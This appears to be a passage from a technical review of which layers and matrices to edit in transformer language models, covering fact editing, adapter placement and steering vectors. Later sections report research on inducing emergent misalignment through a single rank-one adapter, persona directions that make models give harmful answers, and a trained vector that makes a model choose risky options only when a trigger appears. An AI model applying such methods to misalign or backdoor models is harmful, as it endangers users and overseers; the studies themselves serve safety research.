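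How much a fact's representation overlaps with other knowledge may matter more than its location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep when they represented it more separately from the unwanted knowledge. Overlapping keys cause the same problem in a down-projection edit. Causal tracing doesn't measure this overlap, so it can identify the blocks that matter most for a fact, but not which of them can be changed with the least damage.

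## How do the linear layers compare when the same change is tried in each?

Causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. The alternative is to make the same change in many places and compare the results. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this kind for factual edits.

### Training one location at a time

Yang and colleagues changed the weights by fine-tuning, which had a poor reputation among researchers who edit models. They blame much of this on the order of training. Earlier researchers had trained on each fact until the model learned it and never returned to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues went through the whole set several times, as in ordinary training. On 1,000 ZsRE facts, this alone raised the efficacy of an existing method, FT-M, from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent on Llama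 3 8B and from 41.1 to 100 per cent on Mistral 7B. Averaging the gradients over batches of facts then reduced the damage to the models' general abilities.

With this procedure, they trained one location at a time in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tried five options in every block: the whole block, all its attention matrices, all its MLP matrices, the up-projection alone and the down-projection alone. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks, so it required 160 runs. In each run they taught the model 1,000 ZsRE facts. They then scored efficacy, generalisation and what they call capability, which is the edited model's average score on tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and translation.

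Almost every location gave near-perfect efficacy, except that training a whole block, all of its attention, or all of its MLP occasionally lowered efficacy in certain blocks. The down-projection was the most stable location. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that ROME works in most blocks.

Efficacy is therefore not enough to choose where to edit, and the other two scores, generalisation and capability, were highest in different places. Edits carried over better to rewordings when more matrices were trained at once, but training a single MLP matrix did less harm to capability. Generalisation was highest in early blocks, roughly 3 to 8. It peaked again, less strongly, around blocks 20 to 25 and then declined. Capability also peaked early and late, but was highest in the later blocks.

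Yang and colleagues chose where to edit mainly by how well the model kept its general abilities. They argue that an edit must not damage these abilities, and that training on several wordings of each fact can improve generalisation afterwards. They chose the down-projection of block 22 in Llama 3 8B, the down-projection of block 6 in Qwen2.5-7B and the whole of block 23 in Mistral 7B. As a general rule, they recommend the down-projection of a later block. Only their choice for Llama 3 8B follows that rule exactly, although they report that later blocks also gave strong results in Qwen2.5-7B.

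The evidence for the down-projection in particular is limited. The up-projection also had the advantage in capability, and the sweep did not include the gate projection, or the attention output projection on its own. The result does favour a single MLP matrix over the four attention matrices together, even though the single matrix is larger. In Llama 3 8B, a block's down-projection has 59 million parameters, while its four attention matrices have about 42 million in total.

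Capability tests also don't measure locality, so the sweep cannot show which location best protects neighbouring facts. For example, an edit that made the model place every Seattle landmark in Paris would hardly affect a translation test.

The finished method, LocFT-BF, did much better than closed-form editors on 3,000 ZsRE facts. On Llama 3 8B it reached 99.0 per cent efficacy and 75.8 per cent generalisation, compared with 64.5 and 40.6 for AlphaEdit, and capability was 57.0 after editing, compared with 57.3 before. On Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF reached 98.9 per cent efficacy and AlphaEdit only 2.7. Both methods change down-projections in these models, so the kind of matrix cannot explain the gap. In Qwen2.5-7B the depth is also similar, because LocFT-BF edits block 6, which is within the range that closed-form editors usually change. The training procedure probably made most of the difference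 in that model.

LocFT-BF generalised poorly on CounterFact, with scores from 11.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B to 39.5 per cent on Mistral 7B. The generalisation tests put irrelevant text before the edited prompt, and adding similar text during training improved the scores substantially.

In larger models, where repeating the sweep would have taken too much compute, Yang and colleagues reused block 6 or the block at the same relative depth, which is block 19 in the 80-block Qwen2.5-72B. Efficacy stayed at 98.6 per cent or higher with both choices. Generalisation fell from 83.4 per cent in the 7B model to between 65 and 70 per cent in the 32B and 72B models. A new sweep might have found better locations.

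### Changing attention and MLP output matrices together

IntAttn-Edit, by Liu and colleagues, applies the closed-form calculation to the attention output projection as well as the down-projection. For the attention matrix, the key is the vector of results that the heads have gathered. The method calculates a change for each matrix and scales the two by attention's estimated share $\alpha$ of the stored knowledge:

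$$\widehat{W}_{\text{down}} = W_{\text{down}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{down}}, \qquad \widehat{W}_{\text{attn}} = W_{\text{attn}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{attn}}.$$

In both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, the edit covers the down-projections of blocks 4 to 8. It also covers the attention output projections of blocks 2 to 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and blocks 3 to 6 in Mistral 7B. Each cell in the table lists efficacy, portability and locality as percentages after a batch of 500 ZsRE edits. Portability is accuracy on related questions that depend on the new fact.

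| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| IntAttn-Edit | 86.2 / 55.4 / 34.4 | 92.1 / 56.3 / 34.4 |
| MEMIT | 83.6 / 54.2 / 32.8 | 91.1 / 54.7 / 32.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.5 / 37.8 / 21.1 | 86.9 / 52.2 / 29.7 |

The gains over MEMIT were small but consistent across the three scores. They were larger for 500 counterfactual edits to Mistral 7B, where IntAttn-Edit's efficacy was 77.8 per cent and MEMIT's was 72.2. Liu and colleagues write that IntAttn-Edit had the best efficacy on ZsRE for every batch size, but AlphaEdit scored higher with 300 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, at 95.0 per cent to IntAttn-Edit's 94.0.

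These gains may not have come from editing attention, because the method also shrinks the change to the down-projections, to 0.9 of its size in Mistral 7B and 0.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues found that shrinking AlphaEdit's changes to 0.9 improved its combined score without any attention edit. A fair test would shrink MEMIT's changes by the same amount and leave attention unedited. When Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$, moderate values worked best. Giving attention more weight slightly improved locality and fluency but lowered efficacy and portability.

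PMET, a 2024 method by Xiaopeng Li and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find desired changes to the attention output and the MLP output at the same time, but writes only the MLP's change into the weights (Park and Jo, 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*). In Park and Jo's tests on two models, PMET reached 95 and 96 per cent efficacy for one-token answers, while AlphaEdit reached 93 and 100. PMET could therefore change short answers without editing the attention weights.

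### All seven matrices, after fine-tuning

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *POME*, tested all seven kinds of matrix in a block separately, but they were not inserting new knowledge. POME reshapes a change that fine-tuning has already made. It takes the difference $\Delta W$ between a matrix after fine-tuning and before, and splits it into perpendicular directions of different strengths by singular value decomposition. It then keeps the stronger half of the directions and gives them all the same strength:

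$$\Delta W = U \Sigma V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad c\, U_k V_k^\top,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions kept and a small validation set determines the scale $c$. The idea comes from Muon, a training algorithm that evens out each update in a similar way.

They fine-tuned three models on mathematics problems and then applied POME to one kind of matrix at a time. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

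| Matrices reshaped | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| Query projection | 43.4 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| Key projection | 43.8 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Value projection | 43.7 | 56.0 | 59.8 |
| Attention output projection | 44.1 | 56.4 | 60.0 |
| Gate projection | 44.4 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Up-projection | 44.7 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| Down-projection | 44.0 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

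POME helped most when applied to the up-projection in both Llama models and to the down-projection in Gemma 2. Applying it to the down-projection in Llama 3 8B made no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates the MLP's updates in a few directions, which leaves more for POME to rebalance in the MLP than in attention.

These differences are mostly around one point and come from a single training run per model. Another random seed could change a score by as much: before any reshaping, Gemma 2's accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 81.0 to 82.2 per cent over three seeds. Reshaping the up-projection improved accuracy on both tests in every model and with every seed, by 0.3 to 3.0 points, but the comparison with the other matrices was not repeated across seeds. The table also ranks matrices by how much an existing update benefits from rebalancing, which may not match how well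 a new edit to each matrix would work.

### Where to put low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap and very common way to fine-tune large models. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

$$W + s\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $s$ is a fixed scale. The pair is called an adapter of rank $r$. Its product is a sum of $r$ rank-one edits, and it adds $r$ parameters for each input and each output of the matrix. Edward Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA in 2021, recommended putting adapters only on the attention matrices.

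Later tests mostly favour the MLP, but a fair test has to match the number of trained parameters as well as the data. In Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 adapters have 0.49 billion parameters on the MLPs and 0.25 billion on attention, because the MLP matrices are wider. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) therefore compared rank-256 attention adapters with rank-128 MLP adapters, which have 0.24 billion parameters. The attention adapters did clearly worse, and adding them to MLP adapters brought no further benefit. The same pattern held in training on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each setup, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the result. They also note that an earlier study, QLoRA, found that adapting attention alone was worst, but that adapting both attention and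 the MLP was better than adapting the MLP alone.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information adapters can hold depending on where they are placed. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that each sequence carried exactly 704 bits. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so if the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference.

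In a model with 2.2 million parameters, rank-5 adapters on the MLPs stored 3.06 bits per trained parameter and rank-8 adapters on attention stored 2.03. Both had about 37,000 parameters. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, after much shorter training, the MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapters stored 0.53. The attention adapters in that model stored nothing at a higher learning rate, so some of the gap may reflect how hard attention adapters are to train.

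Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter changes the vector at a token's own position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier tokens. The frozen network around the adapter also affects how much it stores. When they used a randomly initialised model instead of a pretrained one and let training adjust the scale of its output scores, attention adapters stored 31 per cent more and MLP adapters at most 7 per cent more. This may partly explain why their result differs from that of Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained whole models from scratch and found that attention could store as much per parameter as the MLP.

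*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested adapters that memorise a document, rather than random tokens, so that the model can answer questions about it without seeing it. Attention adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower on ROUGE-L than MLP adapters. Using both gave no consistent improvement over MLP adapters alone, scoring 0.208 against 0.207 for the MLP on one dataset and 0.221 against 0.231 on another.

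Much of an adapter's effect can come through layers it does not modify. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) examined models with adapters only on the query, key and value projections. When the researchers intervened on each block's MLP and attention outputs in turn, the MLPs accounted for 58.4 per cent of the measured effect. The MLPs' weights had not changed, but they were processing what the altered attention had added to the residual stream.

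Few of these tests distinguish between the MLP's own matrices. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, do so, and their results favour a single early down-projection. For every matrix in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated how strong a training signal an adapter would receive at the start. At one token, the gradient for a matrix with input $a$ is $\delta a^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. The squared size of the gradient is therefore

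$$\|\delta a^\top\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2\,\|a\|^2,$$

which is large when the error signal and the input are both large. One down-projection stood out in each model, in block 6 of Qwen3-8B and block 1 of Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, it accounted for 15 to 18 per cent of the total over 252 matrices. Zhang and colleagues trace this to an input concentrated in a few hidden units, at a depth where the error signal is also large.

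They then trained an adapter on that matrix alone, which needed only 0.7 per cent as many parameters as adapters on every matrix. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.0 on six tests before general instruction training, 61.8 after training with the single adapter, and 58.2 after training with adapters on every matrix. Most of the single adapter's advantage in Llama therefore came from avoiding a drop in scores. On GSM8K, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 77.9 per cent with adapters on every matrix, but only to 84.9 per cent with the single adapter. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.7 before training, 68.6 with the single adapter, and 67.4 with adapters on every matrix. The single adapter's advantage was smaller in Qwen3-8B, but most of it was an improvement on the original model.

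Zhang and colleagues also compared several placements in Llama 3.1 8B on seven tests.

| Adapter placement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Down-projection, block 1 | 63.0 |
| Value projection, block 0 | 61.0 |
| Value projection, block 1 | 59.6 |
| Value projection, block 9 | 57.4 |
| Attention output projection, block 11 | 55.8 |
| All attention matrices | 60.2 |
| All MLP matrices | 60.1 |

Only the two adapters in block 1 allow a comparison of matrices within the same block, and the down-projection adapter was 3.4 points ahead of the value-projection adapter. The table has no down-projection adapter from any other block, so it cannot show how much the choice of block contributed.

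Attention and MLP adapters scored about the same here, contrary to the results from Thinking Machines Lab. Parameter counts don't explain this, because at the default rank of 64 the MLP adapters would have had about twice as many parameters as the attention adapters. The results more likely differ because Thinking Machines Lab mostly measured how well a model had learned its training data, while Zhang and colleagues used general tests. The original model averages 60.0 on the same seven tests, so neither broad placement noticeably improved the average, and a better placement had little chance to show an advantage.

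### Other architectures

Other kinds of model offer different choices of layer to edit. In some, the down-projection is still the natural target, but each block may have several, or the usual way of computing the edit may fail.

Masked diffusion language models start from an answer made entirely of mask tokens and fill it in over several steps, and every position can attend to text on both sides. Park and Jo applied MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and to ordinary models of the same size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all four, the best place to edit was the early to middle MLPs at the subject's last token. LLaDA is stronger evidence than Dream that this holds for diffusion models, because Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

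Longer answers were much harder to edit in the diffusion models. Between one-token and four-token answers, efficacy fell from 92 to 27 per cent in LLaDA, but only from 98 to 89 per cent in Llama 3 8B. The search for the new value had used only a fully masked answer, but the model's input changes as soon as it fills in the first token. Because attention runs in both directions, this can alter the key at the subject's last token, which is impossible in an ordinary left-to-right model. Among four-token answers that LLaDA initially predicted correctly, revealing one correct token made at least one of the others wrong in 53 per cent of cases. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, efficacy on four-token answers rose from 27 to 73 per cent with the same matrices, which suggests that the location was already suitable.

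Multimodal models connect a vision encoder to a language model, so an editor must first choose which to edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* compares fine-tuning a small part of each. In Gemma 3, training one late block of the language model gave 100 per cent efficacy and 99 per cent generalisation. Training a block of the vision encoder gave 18 and 11 per cent, even with more training steps. In InternVL3.5, the vision-side edit trained the layers that connect the encoder to the language model, and reached 93 per cent efficacy but only 58 per cent generalisation.

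The vision-side edits had perfect locality on questions without an image, but only because such questions never pass through the edited part. On unrelated questions about the same image, they preserved 8 per cent of answers in Gemma 3 and 5 per cent in InternVL3.5, against 23 and 18 per cent for the language-model edits. The paper's own editor, LDKE, changes the up- and down-projections in the later half of the language model, but not the gate projections. Its locality is much higher, but a separate classifier determines whether each question uses the edited weights, so the score is not evidence about which matrices to edit.

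**Mixture-of-experts models** have several MLPs in each block, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An edit to one expert's down-projection affects only the tokens sent to that expert, so a reworded prompt could be routed to other experts and miss the edit. Some of these models have a shared expert that processes every token, which avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues edited the shared expert's down-projection in block 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. After 1,000 edits, efficacy was 96.3 per cent and generalisation was 40.7 per cent, while capability fell from 47.1 to 45.6.

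Thinking Machines Lab trained a separate adapter on each expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B and divided the total rank by eight, the number of experts active at a time. MLP adapters again did better than attention adapters. Raschka, in *where to insert lora adapters*, warns that adapters on every linear layer of a mixture-of-experts model can be far larger than expected, and advises listing the selected matrices before training.

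*Auto-Features* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid model, to find car features in text, and tested whether its linear-attention parts need adapters. With adapters on all linear layers, the model scored 64.54 per cent. Leaving adapters off the projections in the 24 linear-attention parts cut the number of trained parameters by 30 per cent, and the model scored 64.49 per cent. Both versions kept adapters on the MLPs of all 32 blocks.

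**Text-to-image models** often receive the prompt through cross-attention, in which the image supplies the queries and the text supplies the keys and values. Editors of these models often rewrite the cross-attention key and value projections instead of an MLP matrix. Both take the text encoder's vector $c$ for each token as input, so $c$ can serve as the key of a linear memory. To make a model draw roses as if the prompt asked for blue roses, an editor can look for a small change that satisfies

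$$(W + \Delta)\,c_{\text{rose}} = W\,c_{\text{blue rose}}$$

and disturbs the outputs for other words as little as possible. This is ROME's least-squares problem, except that the new value comes directly from a second prompt, without gradient descent. The text vector also stays the same while the image takes shape, so one key works at every step.

*Adapters as Data* (2026) places adapters on the query and value projections and freezes the key projections. In cross-attention, changing the value projection alters what a word adds to the image, while changing the query or key projection alters which parts of the image the word affects.

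## Which layer suits a change of behaviour rather than of fact?

An edit to a fact, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris, can use the vector at the last token of the subject's name as its key, because that vector identifies the subject. A change of behaviour, such as reasoning for longer or giving riskier advice, usually has no such token. It has to take effect on many prompts, and often at every word of the answer. To add a behaviour, an editor needs only one matrix that can write the right direction to the residual stream, and a down-projection does this well. Removing a behaviour is harder, because many parts of the network may contribute to it, and any unedited matrix can keep writing the same direction.

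### Behaviours as directions

Researchers usually find the direction for a behaviour by comparing averages. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, studied reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that sometimes reason too briefly and then get easy problems wrong. They collected a model's answers to 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems and kept those with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and those with fewer than 100. They fed both groups back through the model and averaged the residual stream over the reasoning tokens. The direction at block $\ell$ is the difference

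$$s_\ell = \bar h_{\ell,\text{long}} - \bar h_{\ell,\text{short}}.$$

Adding a small multiple of the direction $s_\ell$ at every block lengthened the model's reasoning, and subtracting it shortened it. On grade-school problems, longer reasoning raised an 8B model's accuracy by about 10 per cent but lowered a 1.5B model's by a similar amount, so the direction controls the length of the reasoning, not its quality. When Sun and colleagues steered one block at a time, the middle blocks had the largest effect.

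A direction can also represent the kind of speaker a model is imitating. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Since the response was identical, any difference in the residual stream came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including sports and code, and found a few directions for each. Directions from different domains overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. Adding the shared directions to the unmodified model caused it to give harmful but coherent answers up to 45 per cent of the time. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

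The right direction depends on the block. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors for mathematics, one block at a time, and performance improved for most blocks. But by the time a vector's effect reached a later block, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. An editor should therefore measure the direction in the block they plan to edit.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also learn such a direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, then tested whether it could identify its own attitude to risk. A rank-64 adapter on the down-projection of block 22 did as well as adapters on every MLP matrix in the model. Although an adapter of that rank can write 64 independent directions, this one wrote nearly the same direction, up to sign, at every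 token the researchers checked, including in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they passed the vector from a model trained to choose safe options through the output layer, the highest-scoring words included "cautious", "lowering" and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

Two of their other tasks had a natural key, because the model had to infer what a codename stood for. Edits for these tasks worked best in earlier blocks, at block 15 for a codename that meant Tokyo and block 2 for one that meant the function $3x+2$. Gemma 3 has an extra normalisation between the down-projection and the residual stream, which rescales whatever an edit to the down-projection writes.

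### From a steering vector to a weight edit

An editor can store a steering vector $s$ in a down-projection by picking a hidden unit whose activation is always close to some value $\mu$ and adding $s/\mu$ to its column. The model then adds roughly $s$ at every token, as in the near-constant edits that Syed found. Skianis and Likas tested a scripted version on six small tasks, which measured how 16 worked examples in the prompt shift the residual stream at the final token, then wrote that shift into the weights. The edited model averaged 56 per cent on the tasks with no examples in the prompt, but its accuracy on the other five tasks, with examples in the prompt, fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

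A detector in the unit's gate and up-projection rows makes the unit write only in the right context, and the unit's down-projection column determines what it writes. If a token's input points in the opposite direction to the detector, the unit adds almost nothing, whereas a plain rank-one edit would subtract part of $s$. In a second version, the script used regression to find the vector to detect, separating the last token of a task prompt from other positions and from general text, and it used whichever hidden unit contributed least to the model. With this detector, average accuracy on the task was 59 per cent, and accuracy on the other tasks fell by only 0.4 points.

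*Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that also accepts images, to make it better at transcribing documents. On Arabic pages, Qwen tended to write web-page code where the reference transcriptions used markdown, a simpler format. Its activations distinguished pages with tables from pages of prose very well, but this distinction did not affect its choice of format. Opus 5.5 built a detector from gated hidden units that switched prose pages to markdown and left table pages unchanged. On two hidden test sets, the character error rate fell by 6 and 9 per cent, which is small enough to be partly noise.

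Hennara and colleagues also found a limit to such edits. Opus 5.5 found that the references for English handwriting put a space before each punctuation mark, and added a rank-one term that made the model do the same. The word error rate fell from 0.35 to 0.20, but the character error rate fell only from 0.08 to 0.07, because the model recognised the words about as well as before. The model could hardly read Arabic handwriting, and no edit gave it that ability.

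A constant vector can still produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained one that made Gemma choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt, and it worked on nearly all unseen prompts of the same kind. The vector seems to change the queries of later attention heads so that they attend to the trigger if it is present. When the researchers restored the original queries at that token in all blocks, the effect disappeared. In a case like this, the edit needs no key because existing attention heads detect the trigger.

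### What AI editors write when given sixteen examples

Skianis and Likas also gave the six tasks to four AI editors, which could change any weight in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The tasks were to give a word's opposite, name a country's capital, put a verb in the past tense, translate into French, double a number, and add seven to a number. Each editor received 16 examples and could run the model 50 times, but could not use gradients. Before editing, the model scored between 0 and 3 per cent without examples in its prompt, usually because it copied the input.

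The table compares the edits with prompting and with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples. The editors' rows cover finished runs only.

| Method | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Accuracy, question-and-answer wording (%) | Median entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 89.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 13.4 | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 31.1 | 4,358,075 |
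| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 16.0 | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 12.8 | 545,664 |
| Low-rank adapters on query and value projections | 87.9 | 59.6 | 22,020,064 |
| Rank-one fine-tuning of one down-projection | 88.2 | 48.1 | 4,358,143 |

Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, nearly matched prompting while changing about 0.002 per cent of the weights. A unit with its own detector takes 2,688 numbers in the edited model, so Fable 5.1's typical edit was about the size of three such units. Across all editors, the main strategy in 89 of 138 classified runs was to write the examples' activation shift into the weights. Most editors called this shift by the name researchers use, though the instructions did not mention it.

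These scores somewhat overstate the editors' performance. With unfinished runs included, Opus 5.5 falls to 80.5 per cent, below both kinds of fine-tuning. Three of the four editors also often wrote extra examples from their own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Fable 5.1 scored 79.5 per cent on one split of the data, where the fine-tuning methods scored between 85.5 and 87.5 per cent.

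Performance drops under a new wording because the detectors respond mainly to the format of the prompt. In the working edits that used detectors, the largest unit had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. Edits for two tasks also rarely worked together in one model, because both would fire on the same prompts. Telling GPT-6 Astra about four wordings helped with those four, but its edits averaged 20.9 per cent on five others. The fine-tuned models did little better on those five, at 17 to 30 per cent, while examples in the prompt gave 80 per cent.

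Writing one fixed vector also did not work for every task. The script with a detector scored between 82 and 90 per cent on opposites, capitals and past tenses, but 38 per cent on French and close to zero on arithmetic. The AI editors did much better on these tasks because they changed their approach when it failed. In one past-tense run, Fable 5.1 found a wording that the unedited model already answered correctly, then edited the weights so that the model treated the test format like that wording.

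Some tasks need information from several tokens, which no MLP can gather. To make Qwen2.5-7B count the letters in a word, Gemini 4 Argon wrote the length of every vocabulary entry into the embeddings and used an attention head to add up the lengths of the word's tokens. This scored 100 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for prompting, but changed nearly every parameter in the model. Editing attention seems to have been unnecessary for the six simpler tasks, since GPT-6 Astra edited only MLP matrices and the embeddings in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

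### Broad misalignment from one down-projection

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that one rank-one adapter on the down-projection of a middle block in Qwen2.5-14B is enough to cause it.

A rank-one edit to a down-projection is easy to study because its output direction is fixed. Researchers can treat everything the model learned as a single steering vector of varying strength.

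Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used a single rank-one adapter to test how lasting the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and checked its answers to eight harmless questions on other subjects. Misaligned answers soon appeared in the first phase, and about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of them. The second round of risky advice misaligned the model again once the researchers matched the safe and risky answers in length. With the original data, in which the safe answers were much longer, the model had seemed immune to that round. This apparent immunity came from the length of the texts, so it is little evidence about the adapter or its location.

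The effect also depends on how much of the model can change during training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code caused broad misalignment with low-rank adapters, but not when all weights could change. The model's activations moved slightly towards a misalignment direction with a rank-one adapter (cosine 0.17) and slightly away from it with full fine-tuning (cosine −0.10). On a second set of prompts, one of the signs changed, but full fine-tuning still moved the model less in the misaligned direction. A single adapter can therefore show that changing one matrix is enough to misalign a model, but full fine-tuning on the same data may not move the model in the same direction.

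### Removing a behaviour from the matrices that write it

Work on toxic language illustrates two ways to suppress a behaviour in an MLP. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues found columns in the down-projections of GPT-2 Medium that promote toxic words. Training the model to prefer harmless text hardly changed these columns. It mostly shifted the residual stream so that the hidden units behind them fired less. Rheeya Uppaal and colleagues changed the down-projections themselves. They compared toxic and harmless texts to find a toxic subspace, and projected it out of these matrices in later blocks:

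$$W' = (I - P)\,W,$$

where $P$ projects onto the toxic subspace. This also made models less toxic, and unlike the training it changed what the columns write.

Such a projection only stops the edited matrices from writing those directions. Nadaf tried it on misalignment by projecting the persona directions out of the columns that write to the stream. The edited model still became misaligned when Nadaf added the same directions at run time, at the same strength as before. This is unsurprising, because adding them at run time bypasses the edited matrices and tests only whether later parts of the network still respond. A more informative result is that when Nadaf measured the persona directions again in the edited model, about 97 per cent of them lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

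Nadaf also removed the persona component from the weight changes of models that fine-tuning had already misaligned. This did not reduce the misalignment, probably because that component made up only 0.3 per cent of the total change. Preventing the writing matrices from learning along the persona directions during training was equally ineffective, with 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. Restrictions on the weights may have done so little because a matrix can write some other direction that later blocks turn into the unwanted one.

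Removing the directions from the stream itself worked much better. When Nadaf did this throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. When Nadaf did it only while the trained model generated answers, misalignment fell by about a third. All these results come from one 14B model, and other ways of choosing which weight directions to edit might do better.

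### Cases that favour attention

Sun and colleagues had more success in removing a direction from weights, and they did it in attention. For each head, they averaged what it adds to the stream during overly short reasoning, and measured how far this pointed towards shorter reasoning. A few heads, mostly in middle blocks, stood out. ThinkEdit takes the top 2 per cent of heads and removes the direction from their columns $O$ of the attention output projection:

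$$O' = (I - \hat s\,\hat s^\top)\,O,$$

where $\hat s$ is the reasoning-length direction scaled to length one. This changes 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. The effect varies with the input, since a head that writes nothing along $\hat s$ at some token behaves there as it did before.

The table shows accuracy before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs. The last column covers only the 5 per cent of answers with the shortest reasoning.

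| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, shortest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 79.2 → 83.3 | 82.2 → 82.7 | 82.4 → 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 3 8B | 82.3 → 89.0 | 87.3 → 87.6 | 82.0 → 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 90.8 → 93.5 | 91.5 → 91.8 | 86.4 → 89.6 |

The edit helped mainly on the easier problems and the shortest answers. In the 8B model, the shortest 5 per cent of answers on MATH-500 grew from an average of 160 tokens to 305, while reasoning length over all answers and tests rose by only 3.6 per cent. The benefit is somewhat smaller than the last column suggests, because the shortest answers before and after the edit may be to different problems.

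ThinkEdit selects only among attention heads, so its results don't show that attention is the best place for this edit. Sun and colleagues also measured the reasoning-length direction after each MLP, and steering with that direction also controlled length. Applying the same projection to a few down-projection matrices might have worked too.

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, make a much broader claim for attention, proposing that its output projection is the most important matrix for reasoning, and perhaps the only one that matters. They compared ordinary Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. In the 14B and 32B models, training had changed the attention output projections at least twice as much as any other kind of matrix. A large change doesn't prove that a matrix is responsible for the new ability, so they also moved matrices from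 one model to the other.

In a 1.5B model, replacing only the attention output projections with those of the reasoning version raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 6.7 to 20.0 per cent, close to the reasoning version's 23.3. The test has only 30 problems, however, so the gain was four more correct answers. Replacing all the MLPs instead made the model produce gibberish. In models of 7B and above, swapping the attention output projections did not bring a notable improvement. Shao and Wu suspect that the replacement matrices did not fit the larger models' normalisation weights.

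They therefore trained selected matrices in larger models on 1,000 reasoning examples. The embeddings, output layer and normalisation weights were trainable in every version.

| Other matrices trained in Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| Attention output projection | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| All attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
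| All matrices | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Shao and Wu recovered most of the benefit of training everything by training the attention output projections, though they recovered less of it on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. They did not train an MLP matrix alone, so their comparison shows that the attention output projection is enough for much of the improvement, but not that it is better than the down-projection.

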